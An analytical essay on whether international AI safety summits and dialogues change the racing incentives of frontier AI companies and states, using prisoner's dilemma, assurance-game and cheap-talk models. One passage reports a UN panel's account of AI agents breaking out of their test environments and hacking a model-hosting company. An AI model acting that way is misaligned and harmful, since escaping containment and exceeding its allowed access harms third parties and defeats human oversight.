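# Can International AI Safety Meetings Change Competitive Incentives?

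## The meetings in question and what it means to change an incentive

At international AI safety meetings, held regularly since 2023, governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and how to limit them. These dangers include amateurs using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, developers losing control of AI systems, and conflict between great powers over who owns the strongest systems. Most of these concerns are about a few frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, so a developer that slows down to make its systems safer may fall behind. The effect of the meetings therefore depends largely on whether they change this incentive or only leave participants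 better informed.

### Four kinds of meeting

Multilateral summits are the most visible kind of meeting. Many governments and often companies attend, and the host usually publishes a joint declaration at the end. According to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), 90 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as did the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. The declaration describes several of its initiatives as "voluntary and non-binding".

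Two governments can also talk alone. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments planned to share testing methods and open a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Diplomats call official talks like these Track 1.

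Track 2 talks are unofficial meetings in which experts or former officials take part without negotiating for anyone. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises one such series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings Chinese and Western scientists together. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The group first met in England in 2023. IDAIS records later dialogues in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, each ending in a public statement.

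Finally, company leaders sometimes gather at the invitation of a host who has no power over them. On 17 September 2026 King Charles III received senior figures from the industry at Dumfries House in Scotland. They included Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer (Chan, 2026, *The king and AI*). The king asked them to consider what principles should guide AI development and how to build international cooperation. They made no commitments (Stan, 2026, *We will not lose control of our destiny*).

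Participants in these meetings differ in what they can change. Governments can pass laws and sign treaties, and executives can choose to slow their own companies immediately. The IDAIS scientists can do neither, so any influence they have depends on persuading others to act.

### What the competitors stand to gain

Revenue is the easiest stake to measure. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its rival OpenAI told investors that its revenue for the quarter had jumped nearly 50% to $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Shifts of that size within months give a company good reason to fear the cost of a pause.

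Investment matters as much, because the work is expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter despite its sales. Both companies have been preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be record offerings, though OpenAI had postponed its own beyond 2026 by the time of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Investment pays for computing power and for the researchers every frontier developer wants to hire, so a company that loses its investors' confidence may soon lose staff as well. The investors are also a large group, since roughly 40% of the stock market depends on AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

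States have broader aims, and many see AI as a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. According to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, the first country to reach AGI might gain new markets, geopolitical leverage, military advantage and influence over technical standards. President Trump made a similar argument when he agreed to the incident channel with China. According to the Straits Times report, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

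### Incentives and awareness

A competitive incentive is what a developer or state expects to gain or lose by moving faster or more cautiously, given what its rivals do. A meeting could change three parts of it.

A meeting could change the payoffs, meaning the profits, penalties and other consequences of each course of action. If governments agreed at a summit to fine any company that released an untested model, rushing a release would become less profitable. A meeting could also change each side's beliefs about what its rivals will do. A company with good evidence that its competitor has halted a training run faces a different decision from one that has to guess. Finally, a meeting could change which options are legally or practically open. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. An exemption could let companies sign a joint slowdown that their lawyers would otherwise warn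 them against. Similarly, a new inspection method could let states make a deal that nobody could have checked before.

Awareness is a belief about the danger itself. A chief executive may leave a summit convinced that the next model could help somebody build a biological weapon, but still face the same customers, investors and rivals. The company would then gain as much from racing as it did before.

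Beliefs and incentives are not entirely separate. People weigh the harms they expect, so a belief about danger can affect the payoffs as the decision-maker sees them. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. They stress that states act on the harm they expect from losing control of AI, whatever the true harm may be. A meeting that makes states expect much greater harm may therefore change the incentive, though how much greater it would have to be depends on the structure of the competition.

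### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual model of that structure is the prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Many people in the industry describe their position similarly. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no single company could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", and Axios called their situation a classic prisoner's dilemma.

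The table below shows the dilemma for two developers. The numbers are illustrative. In each cell, Developer 1's payoff comes first and Developer 2's second.

| | Developer 2 restrains | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Developer 2 restrains, Developer 1 gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If Developer 2 races, Developer 1 gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Developer 1 therefore gets 1 more by racing in either case. The same is true for Developer 2, so both race and each gets 1, even though each would get 3 if both restrained.

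Any set of payoffs in this order produces the same result. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the traditional names for the four payoffs: the temptation to defect against a cooperator (here 4), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0).

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, trusting a rival doesn't remove the incentive to race. Suppose the head of Developer 1 leaves a summit certain that Developer 2 will hold back. Developer 1 still gets a payoff of 4 from racing and 3 from restraint, and trust may even make racing look like an easy win. To change the incentive, a meeting has to change the payoffs, for instance through a penalty greater than 1 for racing, or remove the option to race.

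In the assurance game (also called the stag hunt or, more loosely, the coordination game), by contrast, each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back, and prefers to race otherwise. A side would race because it fears being the only cautious one, not because it is tempted to exploit a cautious rival. The outcome therefore depends on what each side believes about the other, and a conversation might plausibly change those beliefs.

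### Which game the developers are playing

Abraham and colleagues show how one situation can turn into the other. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

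A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore improves its prospects by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in an assurance game if c is larger.

To illustrate the threshold with invented numbers, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. If leaders put the harm from a reckless race at 1, they will race. If a summit frightens them into raising that estimate to 1.5, they will be more aware of the danger but will still race, because the gain is larger. A cautious country stops wanting to exploit another cautious country only if the perceived harm exceeds 2.

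Even then the race may go on. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries suffer c whether or not the other country accelerates too, so c doesn't affect that country's choice and accelerating is still its better option. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues argue that shared fear is not enough for cooperation. The two countries would also need verification, meaning ways to check that each is keeping its promises, and common knowledge, meaning that each knows the risk, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

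In other models, fear of disaster can do more to restrain competitors by itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behavior from which neither firm would gain by departing alone. If the risk is intermediate, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria. If it is high, mutual restraint is the only equilibrium, and the firms need no government to impose it. This result differs from RAND's largely because a firm in this model can lower the danger by pausing when it is ahead, whereas in the RAND model one reckless country is enough to inflict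 the full harm on both.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A meeting that led companies to disclose their unreleased capabilities could therefore make restraint easier to sustain, even if it did not frighten anyone.

These models show which quantities a meeting would have to change, and those may differ by subject, but the models don't measure the actual level of risk. *GT-HarmBench (2026)*, a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI systems, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This design choice is sensible, though it proves nothing about real companies. Two developers might well be unable to trust each other on speed but still be glad to use the same safety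 test if the other does too.

### Voluntary and binding commitments

When meetings produce anything, it is usually a promise. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. At the New Delhi summit, for example, leading AI companies endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described as voluntary agreements. A binding commitment is an obligation that a court, a regulator or a treaty body can enforce. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes such obligations, though it came from the EU's ordinary lawmaking rather than a summit.

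A binding commitment can directly change the payoffs in the table by penalizing racing. It still needs someone to detect violations and someone willing to punish them, and a treaty may change less than its wording suggests if no one can check compliance. A voluntary commitment does not change the legal consequences of racing. At its weakest, it is what economists call cheap talk, a non-binding message that has no direct effect on payoffs. It can still influence behavior if customers, employees or investors would punish a company for breaking its word, or if it gives rivals a believable signal of what the company will do. That signal could matter a great deal in an assurance game, but it matters little in a prisoner's dilemma unless the losses from breaking the promise exceed the gains from racing.

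People who accept these definitions still disagree about what the meetings do. Sceptics think they only raise awareness, because participants return to the same incentives and rivals. Optimists think meetings can change incentives by giving competitors reason to expect restraint from one another and by preparing the rules and inspections that would make racing less rewarding. A third group fears that meetings can make the race worse, by persuading more governments and companies that the prize is too big to lose or by producing rules that protect the leading companies.

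## The view that meetings only spread awareness

Many critics of the AI summits believe that competition continues unchanged afterwards. When the New Delhi summit ended in February 2026, Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, dismissed its declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Free Malaysia Today (2026). Amnesty International objected that voluntary pledges do not replace enforceable regulation, as JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reported. Writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Wheeler (2026) made a similar complaint in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* about a White House accord that lets AI companies define the scope of their own oversight.

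These critics rarely set out the whole argument, but its strongest version has four premises:

1. The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma.
2. A promise without a penalty leaves the payoffs unchanged, so each side gains by promising restraint and then racing.
3. Summits work by consensus, so the least willing participant sets the terms.
4. Companies and states mainly sign what they already meant to do.

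If all four claims are true, participants can learn about the dangers of AI at a summit, but the summit can't change their incentives. The claim about promises is mostly logic, since it follows from game theory once the payoffs are known. Whether the race has those payoffs is a factual question, and so is what the signatories had already planned. The claim about consensus combines logic about vetoes with the factual assumption that every participant in a summit has a veto.

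### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The industry's behavior offers some support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. People in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for this, because an outside penalty is one of the few things that could help them.

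Yet the same people often describe a different game. Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma" in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If assurance would be enough to make them slow down, the companies are in an assurance game instead. But executives' statements can't settle which game they are in, because a company that planned to exploit a cautious rival would ask for assurances too.

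Their actions are somewhat more informative. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A developer in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not slow down at all. Either the companies' payoffs differ from that model, or they gave up too little by slowing down for this to be a real test.

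Governments seem closer to the sceptics' description. Before the two presidents met that month, Trump declared "Whoever wins AI, wins!" and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American debate "fear-mongering" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). In the RAND model, a large prize for coming first and a small shared harm produce a prisoner's dilemma. These statements suggest that Trump believes in the large prize and that the Chinese government doubts the harm. Leaders exaggerate in public, so this is weak evidence of what they privately believe.

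Repetition also complicates the sceptics' premise. Players who meet repeatedly can punish cheating in later rounds, which can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma if they are patient and don't know when the game will end. Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of AGI would end the game. In their model, when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, many more rounds probably lie ahead, and two countries can sustain restraint as long as they do better in the meantime by both being cautious than by both accelerating. As the chance of AGI arriving in a given round approaches certainty, future punishment matters less, until the decision is the same as in a single round. The sceptics' premise therefore becomes more plausible as leaders come to believe that AGI is near, which is also when they are most likely to call a summit about it.

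### Promises without penalties

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that talk can convey information even when lying carries no direct penalty. They imagine an employer with a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant who prefers whichever job suits her ability. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor performance, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim. A developer's assurance that it is careful has the same weakness if careless developers also want a reputation for care.

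Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for promises about future conduct. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants to be believed only when telling the truth. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'll meet you at the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests when two friends want to eat together.

In the two developers' prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, the promise "We will restrain if you do" is neither self-signaling nor self-committing. It is not self-signaling because Developer 1 wants its rival to believe the promise whether or not it plans to keep it. A cautious rival raises Developer 1's payoff from 0 to 3 if Developer 1 restrains and from 1 to 4 if Developer 1 races. The promise is not self-committing because Developer 1 would still get a higher payoff from racing than from keeping its word.

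This analysis also shows that Developer 1 can't get its rival to hold back by falsely promising restraint, because Developer 2 would race even if it believed the promise. Developer 1 gains from lying only if someone else responds, for example a legislature that postpones a law because the companies have promised to behave. The sceptics' slogan that each side gains by promising and then racing therefore needs correcting, but the logic still supports their main conclusion that talk alone doesn't make either developer hold back.

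Talk is more likely to help in an assurance game, though it may fail there too. Farrell and Rabin use a stag hunt in which two hunters get 9 each if both pursue the stag and 7 each if both catch rabbits. If only one pursues the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A promise to hunt the stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to do the same does best by keeping it. But a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to chase the stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann therefore concluded that the promise is not credible. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of his argument but suspect that talking would still help a good deal. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports laboratory results that fit their general approach. Messages worked better than observing a partner's past conduct only where the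 game made the messages believable.

This view rests partly on the factual claim that breaking a summit promise has no penalty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word "commitment" only where going back on one's word is impossible or would leave the party significantly worse off, and many summit pledges would not qualify. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares AI governance arrangements and finds that voluntary commitments by frontier developers fail on four of six criteria and show strain on the other two. Companies revise these commitments on their own, and no forum requires them to justify their safety decisions. The paper also warns that when one developer lowers its standards, the market encourages others to follow.

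That finding concerns how the commitments are designed and doesn't cover informal penalties, such as losing customers or researchers. Sceptics can accept that these penalties exist and still argue that they are smaller than the gain from racing, though nobody has measured either very precisely.

### Consensus and the least willing party

The consensus argument is based on the lowest-common-denominator problem. Suppose three governments would accept mandatory safety-testing delays of up to six months, three months and one week. If all three must agree, the delay will be one week. The other two could sign a three-month agreement without the reluctant government, but if the leading developers are based in its territory, the stronger rule would not cover them and might help them pull ahead.

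The New Delhi summit looks like a good example of a meeting that only spread awareness. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that on the day the declaration was due, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said more than 70 parties had signed and he hoped to pass 80. India held the text back for a day to collect more signatures. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the final text recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and contained no concrete commitments.

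The United States signed it even though the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had said in the same city that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (quoted by Common Dreams). Brookings (2026) took the signature as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. Kak was harsher, arguing that such wide support, especially from a country that had held out the year before, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

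A reluctant government can refuse to sign a declaration but can't stop others from signing. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a non-binding declaration that 60 countries signed, according to eWeek. China did not join the Seoul Declaration in 2024 but signed in Paris the next year, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Hosts can therefore choose between a weaker text with more signatures and a stronger one with fewer. India's delay shows which it preferred, but it doesn't show that there was a stronger draft to weaken.

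A weak safety text may also reflect what most governments want. According to Brookings, in consultations before another international meeting in 2026, governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. If that ranking is typical, the declaration would not have been much tougher without the most reluctant government.

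Trade law is a stronger counterexample because governments agreed to give up their vetoes. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either party could block a ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once in the agreement's history. Under the World Trade Organization, which replaced GATT in 1995, rulings take effect unless every member votes to reject them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that governments would not have accepted the deeper trade cuts of that period without this change. The consensus premise is therefore true of summits so far, but participants could agree on different rules.

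### Signing what was already planned

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom wrote their article to challenge scholars they called the managerial school. These scholars had found that states usually comply with treaties although hardly anyone enforces them, and concluded that punishment matters little. Downs and his co-authors thought this evidence proved much less than it seemed to.

They compare it to a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts in her district and in one that made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that an orchestra with less rehearsal time can choose easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Because of this selection effect, a high compliance rate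 may show only that the treaty required little.

To control for difficulty, Downs and colleagues measure what they call the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so the researchers suggest two rough estimates. One assumes that states would have kept behaving as they did when they signed, and the other extends the trend from the years before signing.

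They also explain why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their illustrative model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can gain for a while by cheating on an agreed cut. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To deter cheating on a 5% cut, a country needs to threaten two periods of retaliation, and even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

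The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s fits the theory of Downs and colleagues. It froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Later treaties fit less well, because the superpowers agreed to eliminate whole classes of missiles and cut strategic warheads by 40% with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so earlier Soviet behavior is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. They may be right, but their reply shows how much a judgment about a treaty's depth depends on that baseline.

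The company commitments from the Seoul summit in May 2024 show how the measure works for AI. Companies promised to develop and implement safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI among the signatories. The commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

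Suppose all eight companies later had a framework, so that compliance was 100%. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024, all before the promise in Seoul, so the promise could account for at most five. Because the practice was already spreading, some of those five might have adopted frameworks anyway. If two would have (an invented number), the promise accounts for only three of the eight.

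Even this could overstate the effect on competition. A company might write a framework because it promised to in Seoul, and still release every model on the date it had planned. A better measure would be how many weeks a framework delayed a release, or how much revenue it cost.

Other agreements suggest similar selection. The initial White House commitments of 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), so they placed few demands on products already on sale. At the G7 meeting in June 2026, AI executives themselves proposed a framework for setting standards, and Brookings urged leaders to accept it only if governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. A spokesperson for the British prime minister explained the country's refusal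 to sign in Paris by saying it would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests". These cases show that participants choose their promises carefully, though they don't prove that the signatories would have done the same things anyway.

Companies and governments would have little reason to avoid ambitious promises if breaking them had no consequences. The United States and Britain, for example, could have signed the Paris text and ignored it. Their refusal suggests that they expected signing to do them some harm, if only through criticism at home. Sceptics can still argue that this harm is large enough to make governments selective about what they sign but too small to outweigh the gains from racing. That position is coherent, but it depends on an estimate of the harm and no longer follows from logic alone.

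### Telling selection from influence

One objection to this view is that signatories sometimes change their behaviour after a meeting. eNCA reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to build binding law on them. Sceptics can accept that companies change and that laws follow summits, and still question whether either would have happened without the meeting.

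Dated company plans would help show whether a meeting changed what a company did. If the company had hired a testing team and drafted its framework before the host invited it, it had probably already decided to do what it promised. If it changed its budget and release schedule only after signing, the meeting is more likely to have influenced it. Most such records are private, although a regulator or a court could demand them.

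Researchers could also compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Suppose that signatories gave 40% of their new models an outside safety test before a summit and 70% afterwards, while the share at other companies rose from 20% to 45%. The signatories' share rose by 30 percentage points, but industry-wide changes might account for 25 of those, leaving 5 for the summit. Even those 5 might not be due to the summit if companies that were already improving faster were more likely to sign. The comparison could also understate the summit's influence if other companies copied the signatories. It would be most convincing if the host had invited companies for reasons unrelated to their safety plans, such as headquarters location.

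Scores for how many promises companies kept can't distinguish between the two explanations, since a company that promised only what it already planned to do would score perfectly. Comparing a company with its own past practice can also understate a promise's effect. If competition weakens safety standards, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues, a company that keeps its old framework may be doing more than it would have done without the promise.

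The most telling case would be a company keeping a promise that had become expensive. Suppose a signatory's tests found a dangerous capability in a model that was ready for sale, while a rival that had made no such promise was about to release a similar one. If the signatory held its model back because of what it had agreed at the summit, and its earlier plans had called for a release, selection would be a poor explanation.

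## The view that meetings can change incentives

Optimists accept that a promise alone is weak, but they think the payoffs are less fixed than sceptics assume. They argue that a meeting can make racing look dangerous to those doing it, give each side reason to expect restraint from the other, set standards for judging companies, and give lawmakers a text to work from. Sam Altman made a general case of this kind to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports him saying that competing countries which "don't always like each other very much" had come together over powerful new technologies before and must do so again.

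### How fear could change the payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a developer gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. Those payoffs leave out any harm that racing does to the racer. Suppose a summit convinces both developers that racing would cause a disaster that harms everyone, lowering each developer's payoff by 2 if one races and by 2.5 if both do. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, restraining alone is worth 0 − 2 = −2, and if both race, each gets 1 − 2.5 = −1.5.

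| | Developer 2 restrains | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 2, −2 | −1.5, −1.5 |

This is an assurance game. Developer 1 does better by restraining if Developer 2 restrains (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and by racing if Developer 2 races (−1.5 rather than −2).

As in the RAND model, mild worry would not be enough. Both developers would also have to be afraid. If Developer 2 still believed in the old payoffs, it would race regardless, and Developer 1, knowing this, would race too, even if it was frightened.

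More governments now talk about AI. It came up in 128 of the 194 national statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But mentioning AI does not show what a government believes about its harms, and many of the speakers were concerned with fair access to the technology. Kratsios, the White House adviser who had rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi, told the Security Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). If he was accurately describing how Washington sees the payoffs, the government with the leading developers still sees them much as the original payoff table does.

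### Experts as a source of shared beliefs

*Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas, is an influential account of how governments come to see their interests differently. An epistemic community is a network of professionals whose expertise governments recognise and whose knowledge bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Haas argued that officials turn to these experts for advice when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. The experts then influence which dangers officials notice, which options they consider and how they understand their own country's interests. Their influence lasts longer if some of them take jobs inside government.

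International meetings could help such a community form and give it access to ministers. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, is an obvious candidate. According to the Center on International Cooperation, as the Assembly opened in September 2026, the panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Governments may find this account harder to dismiss than a rumour because they set up the panel themselves.

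But the experts at the Security Council agreed only that something had gone wrong in such incidents, and disagreed about the main danger and the remedy. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, called for international cooperation against catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, agreed that incidents needed more disclosure but warned against fear-based narratives and wanted wider use of open-source AI. They hardly belong to one epistemic community by Haas's definition, and a minister who prefers to race can still choose which expert to believe.

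### When restraint becomes the better bet

Let *p* be the probability, in a developer's eyes, that its rival will hold back. In the assurance table above, the expected payoff from restraint is 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), and the expected payoff from racing is 2*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*). Restraint is better when

3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 2*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*)

5*p* − 2 > 3.5*p* − 1.5

*p* > 1/3.

Restraint and racing are equally good choices for a developer if the chance that its rival will show restraint is one third. This threshold is below one half because the developer gains 1 by matching a cautious rival and loses only 0.5 by showing restraint when its rival is reckless. A frightened developer can therefore choose restraint even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

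The general form of this calculation comes from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, identified five factors that would make companies more willing to invest in safety when competition rewards speed. One factor, *high trust*, means a higher *p*, the expectation that others will cooperate. The other four concern the payoffs. The table below uses invented numbers to show how the threshold moves when one payoff changes and the rest stay the same.

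| Factor | Example of a change | Restraint pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Original assurance table | None | 33% |
| Shared upside: mutual restraint is worth more | 3 rises to 4 | 20% |
| Low advantage: racing against a cautious rival is worth less | 2 falls to 1 | 20% |
| Low exposure: restraining alone costs less | −2 rises to −1.75 | 20% |
| Shared downside: mutual racing is worse | −1.5 falls to −1.75 | 20% |

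A change of a quarter of a point in either of the last two rows has the same effect as a change of a whole point in either of the two rows above them. The threshold depends on the ratio between what a developer loses by trusting a reckless rival and what it gains by matching a cautious one. In this example, the possible loss is the smaller number, so a small change halves it. A host with limited influence might therefore do more by protecting the company that slows down first than by praising the benefits of safe AI. OpenAI promised roughly this kind of protection in its 2018 charter, which said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help.

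Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified. It treats cooperation as all or nothing, although companies can invest a little more or less in safety, and it assumes that each company can tell what the other has done. They add that coming first may matter less than people suppose, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, companies would be less tempted to race in the first place.

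### Common knowledge

Two developers can both fear the danger and still race. If Developer 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival will hold back, its expected payoff is −0.75 from holding back and about −0.63 from racing, so it races. If a meeting raises that estimate to 40% and the danger and the prizes stay the same, the expected payoff is 0 from holding back and −0.1 from racing, so it holds back.

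Briefing each company privately probably would not produce that change. Developer 1 would learn about the danger without learning that Developer 2 had been convinced too. Even if it found out, it might worry that Developer 2 would race because it still thought Developer 1 was unconvinced. When executives hear the same warning in the same room and see one another respond, they have much less to guess about. Askell and colleagues say that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation, and that misunderstandings may be especially damaging between countries with different languages and cultures.

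At the Security Council, Altman denied that OpenAI was in a race that forced it to make rash decisions. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he said, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), and he promised to do so again. Dario Amodei told the same meeting that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make its releases safe. If each believed the other, both should have raised their estimates of *p*.

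Trust can also fall. Both companies released new models in the week or so between the two men's first calls for a slower pace and their appearance at the Council. They had promised to slow down if they recognised a threat, so the releases did not break their word, but a suspicious rival could take them as a sign that little had changed. Askell and colleagues warn that when one company visibly loses trust in another, the other can lose trust too, and that hostile language about an AI race can become self-fulfilling.

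### Would a racer make the same promise?

Robert Aumann's objection to the stag hunters' promises, from *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), also applies to the assurance table. A developer that secretly plans to race still wants its rival to restrain, because it gets 2 if the rival restrains and −1.5 if the rival races, so it will make the same promise as an honest developer. On his argument, assurances given at a summit should not change *p*.

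One reply is that the promise is self-committing. If Developer 2 believes it and holds back, Developer 1 gets 3 by keeping its word and only 2 by breaking it. Lying makes sense mainly for a developer that expects its rival to ignore the promise or that can no longer change its plans.

Gary Charness tested whether timing matters in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), using a laboratory game with payoffs like those Aumann described. Pairs reached the better outcome more often when the speaker sent a message before choosing an action than after. Clark, Kay and Sefton found more support for Aumann in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001). Communication helped players coordinate in their experiments, but agreements were more fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to choose the cooperative action.

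These results suggest that a promise is more credible if the company can still change course. A developer that has already bought the chips and scheduled the training run is like the player who acts before talking. Its rivals would learn more from a meeting held before the budget decision than from one held just before a launch.

### Experiments on communication

In other experiments, talk could help even where ordinary game theory predicts it won't. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner reported some of the best known in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). In each round, eight students divided tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared resource whose returns, like those of a fishery, fell as the group put more into it. Each student did better by putting in more than was good for the group.

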